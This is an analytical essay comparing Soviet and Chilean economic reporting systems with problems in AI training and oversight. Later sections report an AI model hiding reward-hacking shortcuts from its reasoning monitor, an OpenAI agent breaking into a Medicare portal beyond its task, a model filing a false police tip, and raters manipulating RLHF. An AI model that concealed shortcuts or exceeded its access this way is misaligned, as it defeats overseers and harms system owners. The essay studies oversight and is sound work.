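In this example, an honest proposal is the manager's best choice only if it doesn't affect later targets. The manager also earns more when the tentative target is lower. If that target were 90 instead of 100, with the same bonus attached, an honest proposal of 110 would earn 8 instead of 4.

Suppose the planners use each year's output as the next year's tentative target, and the manager would give up 1 unit of bonus a year to avoid the extra effort of making 110 instead of 100. The table shows the bonus for a manager who always forecasts output correctly, minus 1 unit for each year of extra effort.

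| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 110 every year | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Makes 100 every year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes 100 for four years, then 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The hard-working manager earns one good bonus and then has to work just as hard to avoid losing money. A manager does better by hiding the spare capacity until the last year, perhaps just before moving to another job. All three managers forecast accurately, the last two by holding production down to the forecast, so the scheme fines none of them.

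The Soviet reform tried to prevent this by fixing the targets and rates for a whole five-year plan. With the target fixed at 100, making 110 instead of 100 earns 3 more each year, or 15 over the plan. But planners still have to base the next plan's target on something. If they use output in the fifth year, a manager who makes only 100 that year gives up 3 and keeps the target at 100. In each year of the next plan, the same output then earns 4 more than it would with a target of 110. Weitzman accepted that the reform only made the problem less acute, and he left such long-term calculations out of his model. Snowberger (1977), in a comment on *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse them by adding a second period.

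Fixed targets also help only if managers believe they will stay fixed, and once planners learn that a factory can make 110, it is hard for them to keep asking for 100. The Soviet instructions allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes when some factories' bonus funds grew much larger than others'. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis concludes that the scheme did not work in practice because of this ratchet effect. The slides offer no data, but the conclusion fits what American analysts reported in 1987. They found that Soviet planners still based targets mainly on the level already achieved and that factories still hid capacity with some success.

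### The same reports on a computer

The Soviet government meanwhile spent billions of roubles on computerised management, including the first parts of the planned OGAS. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch describes the result as "garbage in, garbage out". Lower officials often distorted their reports to make things look better than they were, and the computers passed on the distortions in much greater quantity. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. People exchanged accurate information locally, like black-market goods.

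Computers could make some lies harder. On paper, a manager who wanted extra steel could ask for too much. If a computer calculated the request from a list of parts, someone had to falsify the amount of steel in each product to inflate the total, and the error could then spread to other calculations. Managers whom inspectors caught with false figures had sometimes blamed an arithmetic mistake, but that excuse was less convincing when a computer had done the arithmetic. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987) gives this as one reason managers had little enthusiasm for the systems. Fewer than one in ten industrial enterprises had such a system by then, which the report attributes partly to slow and unreliable machines but more to the economic and social environment. Seligman's *The Great Soviet Computer Screw-Up* (1985) also says that Soviet managers had "sneaky reasons"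 for not wanting effective information systems.

Honest figures didn't always help the factory that sent them, either. The Barnaul Radio Factory had one of the best-known systems in the country, but its ministry kept cutting its requests for supplies even when its computer reports were accurate. If the ministry had trusted every request that came from a computer, factories would have learned to pad their data before running the program. But cutting honest requests along with padded ones gave honest managers a reason to start padding.

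### What a plausibility check can catch

Chilean managers could have faced the same temptations. Shalizi points out that Cybersyn needed them to enter their figures honestly, without hiding problems, exaggerating distress or setting themselves easier goals. He also notes that Medina's history doesn't discuss the issue. That omission isn't evidence that the reports were honest, since perhaps nobody looked for false ones. Or perhaps managers had little reason to send them while so few decisions depended on the figures. Shalizi thinks falsification would have mattered if the system had become important. The figures were already starting to affect pay at Mademsa, where employees cited the production charts when they asked for bonuses.

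Beer distrusted the national statistics available to the team building the economic simulator because they were out of date by differing amounts. He planned to replace them with daily figures from the factories, which Cyberstride would first screen for mistakes. This plan was a good way to deal with late figures and typing errors, but not with deliberate lies.

Cyberstride's first check would catch an impossible attendance figure, but not a manager who reported 450 workers present when only 400 of 500 were. Suppose a mill's productivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but the manager keeps reporting values between 0.78 and 0.82. The software can test only whether each new figure is consistent with the same manager's earlier reports, so it would not detect the false ones.

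A manager could also improve the ratios without falsifying any daily figure. Beer measured productivity against capability, so a manager could score higher by persuading the visiting engineer to underestimate what the plant could make. Capability is an estimate, so no statistical check on the daily figures would expose the deception.

Comparing records from different people works better. If a spinning mill reports sending 100 tonnes of yarn and the weaving mill reports receiving 80, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison catches a manager who lies alone, but Soviet suppliers often had help from their customers. A customer who confirmed a late delivery as complete kept the supplier's goodwill, and the two sets of records agreed. The average party investigation in Harrison's data involved five offenders.

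Insiders who reported their superiors were important in exposing such frauds, although colleagues and managers often retaliated against them. A finished Cybersyn would probably have needed inspectors to visit factories and some protection for workers who contradicted their managers. It would also have had to keep the daily readings that Beer wanted to delete, because inspectors would have needed them as evidence.

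### Raters who exaggerate

A Soviet manager who misreported usually wanted an easier target or a bonus. A rater who cares how an AI model behaves may want to influence the model itself, and can do so by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two answers. To make it concrete, suppose rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The developer adds up the two raters' values and trains the model to give the answer with the higher total.

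| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honestly | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honestly | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total if rater 1 pretends** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

If both raters are honest, the model gives answer A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the model gives answer B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.50, and rater 2 gets nothing.

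Raters in RLHF usually choose between answers instead of stating values, but they can still exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, consistent choices imply a strong preference, so a rater who mildly prefers one answer can appear to prefer it strongly by choosing it every time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with one published training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even if every other rater is honest. In their worst case, the rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but accompanies the answer the rater wants.

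They then asked how much benefit is lost by removing the incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting. They showed that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses a theorem from the 1970s. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, one particular voter must decide every outcome.

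Letting one rater decide can lose most of the possible benefit. For example, each of 100 raters might have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth 0.99 to every rater. If one rater decides, the total benefit is 1, but the shared second choice would have given 99. Choosing the deciding rater at random gives everyone a reason to report honestly, but the total is still 1.

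### A median instead of an average

Strategyproof methods can do better if the developer makes further assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then taking the median for each feature instead of the average. Suppose five raters value bluntness at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first rater claims −20, the average falls to −3 but the median is still 1. That rater could change the median only by claiming a value above 1, which would move it further from their true value of −2.

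In practice the developer has to estimate these values from a limited number of comparisons, so a small incentive to lie remains. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many from each rater. That is demanding, since even in Community Alignment the median rater made only 67. The method also assumes that a rater's overall judgment is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. For instance, the developer must be able to make an answer warmer without making it longer.

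The median also ignores how strongly people feel, so the same rule that stops anyone from exaggerating a need hides real needs that are unusually strong. If the travel assistant's wheelchair users had enough at stake, the average would favour mentioning lifts, but the median would still favour the short directions that most users prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but this depends on the median being close to the average. That assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else.

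Weitzman's scheme avoids this trade-off within a single period because the planners eventually count the output and can compare it with the forecast. No later outcome can show whether a rater lied about their taste. Other researchers have designed payments that encourage raters to be truthful, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical. A developer could still copy the Soviet idea for questions with checkable answers. For example, the developer could ask raters to predict how many of a program's tests will pass, and pay them most when the prediction is right.

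Their paper is theoretical, so it shows what a dishonest rater could do but not how many raters try. Someone who judges a few dozen answers for an hourly wage may not care enough about the model to plan a deception. An activist or a company whose products the model might recommend has much more reason to plan one.

### Campaigns and borrowed judgments

A median offers little protection against people who coordinate. Suppose 1,000 honest raters divide 520 to 480 on whether a model should recommend a certain diet. A campaign that recruits 41 more people for the losing side gives it a majority of 521 to 520. None of the recruits has to exaggerate, and they may even be sincere. The result is still misleading because the campaign has changed who took part.

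The developer can defend against this by choosing the raters, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, instead of letting anyone volunteer. An open website such as compar:IA is more exposed, because its organisers can't easily tell a campaign from a school class that has just found it. Some training methods can also tolerate a limited share of falsified comparisons, but the developer has to guess how large that share might be.

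A paid rater may have no opinion to promote and just want to finish. Someone who earns a fixed sum per comparison can get through more of them by pasting the answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict. Developers can mix in questions with known answers to catch people who click at random, but a good chatbot will answer most of these correctly, so the copied verdicts look normal, as the careful manager's figures do.

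When raters copy a chatbot's answers, the developer is paying for human judgment but, unlike in constitutional AI, doesn't know that a machine is judging. The copying also makes the sample look larger than it is. If 70 people divide 40 to 30 and another 30 copy the same chatbot, the chatbot's choice wins by either 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. Requiring written explanations is only a partial safeguard, since a chatbot can write those too. Paying raters for their time instead of for each comparison would weaken the incentive to hurry, and supervising some raters would give the developer a sample to compare with the rest.

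### A penalty on the written reasoning

A developer can also accidentally train a model to disclose less. Many models reason in writing before they answer. If a model takes a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, it often mentions this in its reasoning, where the developer can find it. Google reported in October 2026 that during training it had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on its newest model, and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements.

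Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, as the signs of them did, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

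There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

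Governments and companies that punish bad news have a similar problem. A Soviet director who faced a penalty for reporting 99 per cent of the plan could either produce more or falsely report 100 per cent, and the false report was easier. In Google's run, the model could avoid part of the penalty by changing what it wrote while still taking the shortcut.

The comparison has limits. The Soviet director knew the true figure and decided to hide it. Training can have the same effect without a decision to hide anything, because it makes the penalised kind of reasoning less common and leaves reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut. Altering a monthly report also didn't change how the factory made tanks, whereas penalising a model's written reasoning may change how it solves problems as well as what it reveals, because the model partly works out its answer in that reasoning.

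Google also had remedies that Soviet planners lacked. It could compare training runs with and without the penalty, and it could leave the reasoning alone while still penalising shortcuts it found in the finished solutions. Soviet planners could not so easily stop penalising bad reports, because they relied on the same reports to find out whether factories had met their targets.

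## From warning to action

Even an honest report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. Stafford Beer thought governments usually got their figures too late. He estimated that in the most advanced countries the full economic picture was about nine months old when officials saw it. Medina writes that Chile's older way of collecting economic statistics took six months.

### Why a late remedy can make things worse

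Officials who rely on old figures may apply the right remedy at the wrong time. In an invented example, demand rises 10 per cent above normal, falls 10 per cent below it six months later, and repeats the pattern every twelve months. Officials try to remove half of any deviation they see by cutting public spending when demand is high and raising it when demand is low.

| Month | Demand with no remedy | With an immediate remedy | With a remedy six months late |
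|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | +5% | +10% |
| 6 | −10% | −5% | −15% |
| 12 | +10% | +5% | +17.5% |
| 18 | −10% | −5% | −18.75% |

The officials halve the swings when their figures are up to date. If the figures are six months old, they cut spending in month 6 because of the boom in month 0, just when demand is lowest. The next swing is larger, so they react more strongly. The swings grow towards 20 per cent, twice what they would have been if the officials had done nothing. If they tried to remove the whole deviation instead of half, the swings would never stop growing.

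The harm depends on how long the delay is compared with the cycle. If the same economy took five years to go from one boom to the next, the same remedy with the same six-month delay would reduce the swings from 10 to about 7 per cent. Real economies are less regular, but figures that are recent enough for planning a steelworks may still be useless to a mill with four days' cotton left. Beer gave the example of someone deciding whether to run for a bus. A brain that took half an hour to reach the right answer would be no use.

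The delay also includes the time after the measurement, when someone has to read the figure, decide what to do, give an order and wait for it to take effect. Cyberstride could shorten only the wait for figures, and fast figures combined with slow remedies can themselves cause swings. Suppose a mill is 20 bales of cotton short and an extra delivery takes five days. If the manager sees the shortage every morning and orders another 20 bales, five orders will be on their way before the first arrives, and the mill will end up with 80 bales too many. Fresher figures would not help this manager, who needs to count the cotton already ordered. Beer's caution about overreacting to live approval therefore applies to factories too. He thought cyberneticians could design feedback that allowed for such delays, but they would first have to know how long the delays were.

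### Beer's escalation rule

Sending a warning to the wrong person can also delay action. Under Beer's rule, if Cyberstride found a significant change, it would alert only the managers responsible. They then had a fixed time to bring the figure back to normal in whatever way they thought best. If they failed, the alert automatically became what Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, and went to the next level of management, which also had a time limit.

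Beer made the escalation automatic because managers might be too proud, lazy or corrupt to ask for help. He wanted the engineers and the people in the plant to agree on the time limit for each index, since he thought the system could otherwise become oppressive. Medina notes that Beer called setting these limits "designing freedom". A longer limit gave the plant more freedom but left more time for an unsolved problem to do damage.

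Beer thought no minister should receive daily output figures for a limestone crusher in Arica. Suppose that crusher breaks down. This table shows how the rule would work. The levels are Beer's, but the remedies and times are invented.

| Level | What it might do | Time allowed | Days since the alert when the problem moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Repair the crusher with parts from its own stores | 2 days | 2 |
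| Firm | Borrow a part from another of its plants | 3 days | 5 |
| Sector committee for building materials | Bring in limestone from another firm | 4 days | 9 |
| Construction branch | Postpone building work that needs cement | 5 days | 14 |
| Minister | Release foreign currency to import a part | | |

The minister hears about the crusher only if four levels of management have failed, which Beer said would be a disgrace.

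If plants across the country received 200 alerts a day and each level solved 90 per cent of the problems that reached it, 20 a day would go to the firms, 2 to the sector committees and 0.2 to the branches. One would reach the minister about every 50 days. But if each level solved only 70 per cent, the minister would receive 1.6 a day, or 81 times as many. The rule could therefore keep the minister from being overwhelmed, as Ashby's law requires, but only if the lower levels had the skills and supplies to solve most problems themselves.

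It would also waste time whenever only the top level could help. If the crusher needs an imported part and only the minister can release the foreign currency, the plant stands idle for 14 days before the minister finds out, unless the plant's manager asks for help early. The clock also stops when the figure returns to normal, and the plant supplies that figure, so a manager who wanted to keep officials away could report that the crusher was running again.

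### What happened to the alerts

In practice, the alerts did not follow this path. Medina writes that the team had planned similar management structures for the plants, firms and sector committees but never established them. Most of the levels an alert was supposed to pass through therefore never existed in the form Beer intended.

The alerts were also late. The project began on the state computing company's best machine, an IBM 360/50, but so many other users needed it that results took more than 48 hours. If a plant had two days to solve a problem, that time could have run out before the alert arrived. The team eventually moved the work to a Burroughs 3500, which was in less demand. This shortened the wait for the computer, but staff still had to enter each day's telex figures by hand.

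Accounts differ on who received the results. Benadof told Medina that his office sent them to the control room at the state development corporation without notifying the interventors or going through Beer's escalation procedure. But in her later book, as quoted by Shalizi, Medina writes that the staff alerted the firm, the corporation's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, "all at the same time". The procedure may have changed over time, or Benadof may have remembered only his own office's part in it. In both accounts, the corporation learned of the results before the firm's allotted time had run out.

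Medina remarks that a walk down the hall by someone from the telex room might have been enough to remove one of the main safeguards of a firm's independence. The software could detect a change in a mill's output, but it couldn't stop its operators from telling their colleagues. It is unclear how often officials intervened before a manager had a chance to respond. Even if they rarely did, a manager who expected a telephone call from Santiago after every bad figure had more reason to report good figures.

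If everyone had been told at once, though, headquarters could have started looking for the crusher's imported part on the first day. A compromise would have been to let officials see an alert immediately but forbid them to act on it until the time ran out or the plant asked for help. Officials would then have had to restrain themselves in the middle of an economic crisis.

### The strike of October 1972

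The crisis that made the telex network famous began in Aisén, a remote southern province. Truckers there went on strike because they feared a planned state trucking agency would ruin them. Nearly all their association's members owned just one or two trucks, according to an article in *Chile*, a collection about the Allende years. The strike spread across the country, and shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined it.

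Fernando Flores set up an emergency centre next to Cybersyn's telex room. It had eight sections, each run by someone from the project and covering a matter such as transport or food. There were similar centres in the regions. If the sections shared the network's 2,000 daily messages equally, each received one about every six minutes, day and night. Two senior members of Beer's team organised the sorting of messages into those that needed an immediate decision and those that could be combined into a general picture of the situation.

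Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at the development corporation, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the effects of 40,000 striking truckers. The network could not replace the missing transport. If half of all truck journeys are normally made empty, perfect coordination would at most let the 200 trucks do the work of 400. But the network's messages could help officials decide where the next load of fuel would do the most good.

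Beer thought this was enough because ordinary distribution wastes so much capacity, with trucks standing idle and railway wagons waiting to be unloaded. He reported that one senior minister had said the government would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without the cybernetic tools. The minister had just been through the crisis and had seen the information he received, but he could not know what would have happened if the government had only had telephones.

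Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect with monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors. He estimates that the strike cut total industrial output by about 9 per cent. He then used an economic model to predict how much the loss of trucks should have hurt each sector. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points.

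Edwards tested whether the gap between priority and other sectors could be due to chance by comparing it with the gaps that arise when the priority label is assigned at random. About one random assignment in ten produced a gap at least as large. This is suggestive but weaker than the usual threshold of one in twenty, and much stronger evidence is hard to get with only four priority sectors. The benefit was concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution. Edwards found no measurable protection for food and beverages, which most needed coordination. His results fit the view that the government protected some industries, but they can't separate the effect of the telex machines from that of the soldiers.

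### Messages without the software

Beer saw the strike as a demonstration of cybernetics because messages had led to immediate decisions, several centres could take command, and the staff had filtered an enormous flow of information. Shalizi replies that telegrams would have worked as well, and that telex's main advantage over the telephone was the written record. Sorting urgent messages from routine ones is consistent with Beer's theory, but hospitals and newspaper offices do the same without using the theory.

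The dates support Shalizi on the software. The permanent version of Cyberstride and the operations room were not yet ready, and in July the temporary version had tracked only enough indices to cover about three plants. Even if it had covered every factory, it could only have shown that output was falling, which everyone already knew. Officials needed to know which roads were open, and no index measured that. People could report it by telex because they could type whatever seemed important.

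Beer drew a similar conclusion from what happened next. The government extended the telex network to ministries and the central bank, but not Cyberstride. He wrote that an organisation can quickly use instant communication, and that the filtering can then be fairly crude.

The network also cut the age of the government's economic figures from six months to a few days. Medina reports that after the strike, staff used telex messages from across the country to write a daily summary of production, transport and bottlenecks, which someone carried by hand to the presidential palace. This was probably Cybersyn's clearest success against late feedback, though the government was still slow to fix problems because it could not quickly obtain foreign credit or spare parts.

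None of this broke the strike, which ended with the political settlement that brought three senior military officers into Allende's cabinet. The government used the valuable time the network had gained to reach this settlement, which gave the armed forces more political power.

The truckers went on strike again in late July 1973 and were still on strike when the coup came in September. According to another article in *Chile*, their long conflict with the government cut food supplies to the cities, set off sympathy strikes and helped to break up the system of production Allende had built. The government still had its telex network and its daily summary. Inflation and political violence were much worse than the year before, so comparing the two strikes is not a fair test of the network. But the second strike shows that a government can be well informed about a crisis and still have no remedy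 for it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Developers who discover that an AI system has done something wrong have to decide whom to tell and how soon. A breach in Australia in 2026 shows how long a warning can be delayed when nobody has decided this in advance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

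The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
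| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

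*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that by 24 September the government had announced the breach and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. After a separate incident in July, the company reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and discovered this one. No warning existed in the weeks before the team recorded it, so a faster procedure for passing warnings on would not have helped during that time.

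OpenAI then waited about four more weeks before it told the agency. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A hasty report can be wrong, and people stop reading a company's alerts if many are false alarms. But Cyberstride's alerts contained hardly any detail, because they only had to make someone look. A two-sentence message in August could have prompted the agency to look, with the full account to follow later.

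The message also went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend passed before they began to test whether the weakness was real. Beer's rule would have helped, because an alert that brought no response would have moved up automatically. If Australia had agreed with developers that such a warning goes to the Signals Directorate when an agency doesn't acknowledge it within 24 hours, the directorate would have known on 11 September instead of 15 September. If the rule had also required OpenAI to send the warning within a day of recording the incident, the directorate would have known by 14 August.

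Beer's reason for giving the responsible manager time alone with a problem does not apply well to OpenAI. A broken crusher at a cement works mostly harms the works itself at first, and the manager there knows best how to repair it. OpenAI could keep its own agent away from the portal, but the portal belonged to Services Australia. Only that agency could close the hole, and until it did, somebody else might have found it. The agency should therefore have been told first and given time to make repairs before the news became public. The released messages show that officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

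A smaller case in the United States followed the same pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But it took two months for anyone to detect the mistake and report it to the police, who called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had named a real person and an officer had believed it, two months would have been long enough for the police to investigate that person.

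### Legal deadlines

Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but mostly for very serious ones. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", which leaves the acceptable delay open to dispute.

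The Medicare breach probably did not meet California's definition, which covers events such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a California office that could not repair an Australian website. Both laws mainly keep regulators informed. When an AI agent enters someone's system, the owner needs a separate right to be told, with a deadline that starts when the developer discovers the problem.

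Australia may write its own rules. According to Information Age, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The Australian timeline suggests that such a law should also set deadlines for the government, since the Prime Minister's office took nine days to learn of OpenAI's email.

### Stopping a model

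Notifying people takes time even when everyone is prompt, so developers also need a way to stop a system before they understand what went wrong. OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system can stop the output of any of the company's model jobs within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Chile had nothing so fast, since an official who wanted a factory to stop had to persuade the people in it.

But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If the Medicare agent had kept running until OpenAI recorded the incident, it would have run for up to 54 days before the 35 seconds started. A faster halt, like a faster telex line, shortens only one part of the delay. To shorten the rest, a developer has to watch agents while they work and decide beforehand who may stop one at any hour without asking a superior.

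That person should not need to be very sure of trouble before halting the model. A needless halt usually wastes some computing time and a few hours' work, while failing to halt when necessary might do hundreds of times as much damage. As with a factory alert, this justifies acting on a small chance of trouble, about 0.5 per cent if the damage would be 200 times as great. But stopping a model that a hospital or a power company relies on can also cause harm, so such a customer needs a backup before anyone can safely halt the model on slight evidence.

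Halting also avoids some of the danger of overcorrection, because it doesn't change how the model behaves. If a developer retrains a model because users complain that it flatters them, the model may have become cold by the time the next complaints arrive. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is nearly as safe as halting, because the developer already knows how that version behaves. Either step gives the developer time to find the cause, much as the telex network gave Allende's government time to negotiate, but the developer still has to find a remedy before turning the system back on.

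## Who controlled the channel and who had to respond

People who could fix a problem may prefer not to hear about it. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an officer who ran one of the Soviet army's main computing centres, wrote twice to Nikita Khrushchev. In the first letter he recommended using computers for economic planning, and the government then issued a resolution in favour of them. In the second he proposed a single national network for military and civilian use, and criticised the armed forces' control of computing. The defence ministry intercepted the second letter and opened proceedings against him. Kitov lost his post, his army career and his party membership, according to *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024).

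### Glushkov's network and the two empty chairs

Kitov went on to work in Kiev with Viktor Glushkov, who was designing OGAS. The system would have three tiers. Local centres would digitise the paperwork of factories and other enterprises and send it over telephone lines to regional centres, which would check it and pass it on to Moscow. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) adds that authorised workers and managers could have entered information in a central database open to all its users, and that electronic receipts would have replaced cash. It puts the cost at 20 billion roubles and the staff at 300,000. Other accounts put the cost at 100 billion roubles or more.

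The plan also threatened to move power between ministries. A ministry that collected its own factories' figures had some control over what others knew about them, and would lose it once the factories reported to a common database. The Central Statistical Administration was to oversee OGAS, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, feared that his own ministry would lose influence. Santos Junior writes that other officials, factory managers and even some workers found the scheme intrusive and unclear.

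Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. He was counting on support from Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, but both were absent, officially at state functions elsewhere. Some people later suspected that Garbuzov had threatened reprisals if OGAS went ahead, but nobody has fully explained the absences. At the meeting, Garbuzov proposed installing computers at important production sites without linking them. Glushkov warned that economic difficulties would force the government to return to the question by the late 1970s. The Politburo approved the computers but not the network.

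Glushkov had meant the factory systems to be the first stage of OGAS, but they became the whole of it. The number of computer centres grew from 199 in 1971 to 1,095 in 1985, with about a third of them in Leningrad. Having their own computers did not give factories control, because the ministries' systems stood above theirs. Reason's *The Rise and Fall of Cybernetic Communism* quotes Slava Gerovitch, who compares the ministries to "separate fiefdoms". Each ministry built a system incompatible with the others, and officials used the new computers to protect their power.

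### Rivalry, ambition or too much centralisation

Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the failure to build a Soviet internet on infighting and unregulated competition between institutions. He rejects the idea that the country was too backward, since its armed forces had working computer networks. In the United States, by contrast, government, military and university researchers cooperated on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

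Sensible officials could block a network that would help them all. Suppose that when one of ten ministries shares its data, it gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1 but loses bargaining power worth 4.

| | Result for a ministry that shares | Result for a ministry that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine share | 6 | 9 |
| None of the others share | −3 | 0 |

Each ministry gets a payoff of 6 if all ten share their data and 0 if none do. But whatever the others do, each gains 3 by withholding its own. Someone with authority over all ten could order them to share, but in 1970 the two men best placed to do so were not present.

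In a review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Danny Yee doubts that Soviet institutions were the main reason OGAS failed. He points out that OGAS was an enormous project tied to the reform of the whole economy, whereas the ARPANET began as a plaything for graduate students with no specific goals, and the United States could afford to give them spare computers and telephone lines to use. Yee complains that Peters hardly discusses Soviet computing and telecommunications in general, which makes it hard to rule out a shortage of equipment. Reynolds, too, doubts that early mainframes could have handled so much data.

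The two explanations overlap, because OGAS tried to change so much at once that it gave ministries a reason to resist it. The military networks are consistent with both. They show that Soviet engineers could connect computers when one organisation owned them and wanted the result, but not that they could have connected 20,000 centres belonging to rivals. A smaller network that carried, say, railway timetables would have been a better test of Peters's view, since it would have needed cooperation without threatening anyone's budget.

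Other critics think the design itself was at fault. John Gilbey, in another review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, calls the proposed network "multi-tiered and rigidly directed", almost the opposite of the flexible networks that Western engineers were developing. Peters described it as "decentralised, hierarchical" in the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016). Both descriptions can be right, because Glushkov wanted any terminal to be able to send information to any other, but the authority to set the plan would have stayed in Moscow. A factory could have learned more about its suppliers without gaining any right to choose them. Gerovitch thought the reformers' deeper problem was that they hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined" (quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, 2020).

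### Beer's paper "On Decybernation"

Chilean officials were more welcoming than Garbuzov, but Stafford Beer came to think they were accepting only the parts that suited them. He set out this complaint on 27 April 1973 in "On Decybernation", a paper that borrows a distinction from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. A system's structure is its actual parts and how they fit together, while its organisation is the set of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. A ministry changes its structure when it replaces its typewriters with computers, and its organisation when the factories it used to command gain the right to overrule it.

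Beer argued that the Chilean state would accept the first kind of change and resist the second. Officials had gladly accepted Cyberstride and the operations room, which let them see more from the positions they already held. They dismissed the economic simulator as too far-fetched and ignored the satisfaction meters, the only component that would have let ordinary people send unrequested messages. Beer thought these choices took "the cybernetics out of the cybernetic plan".

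He accepted that members of his team wanted different things from the project, and judged it separately by each objective.

| Objective | What success would have meant | Beer's verdict in April 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Building what the team had set out to build | Achieved |
| Technocratic | Getting managers to act on it | Still possible |
| Social | Helping the people | Ambiguous |
| Political | Creating a new system of government | Failed, as far as he could tell |

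The social result was ambiguous. Beer warned that if somebody took the invention apart, its tools "could become instruments of oppression". He had come to doubt that his training films were enough, and he asked his colleagues for proposals that would change the established order and give workers something to do.

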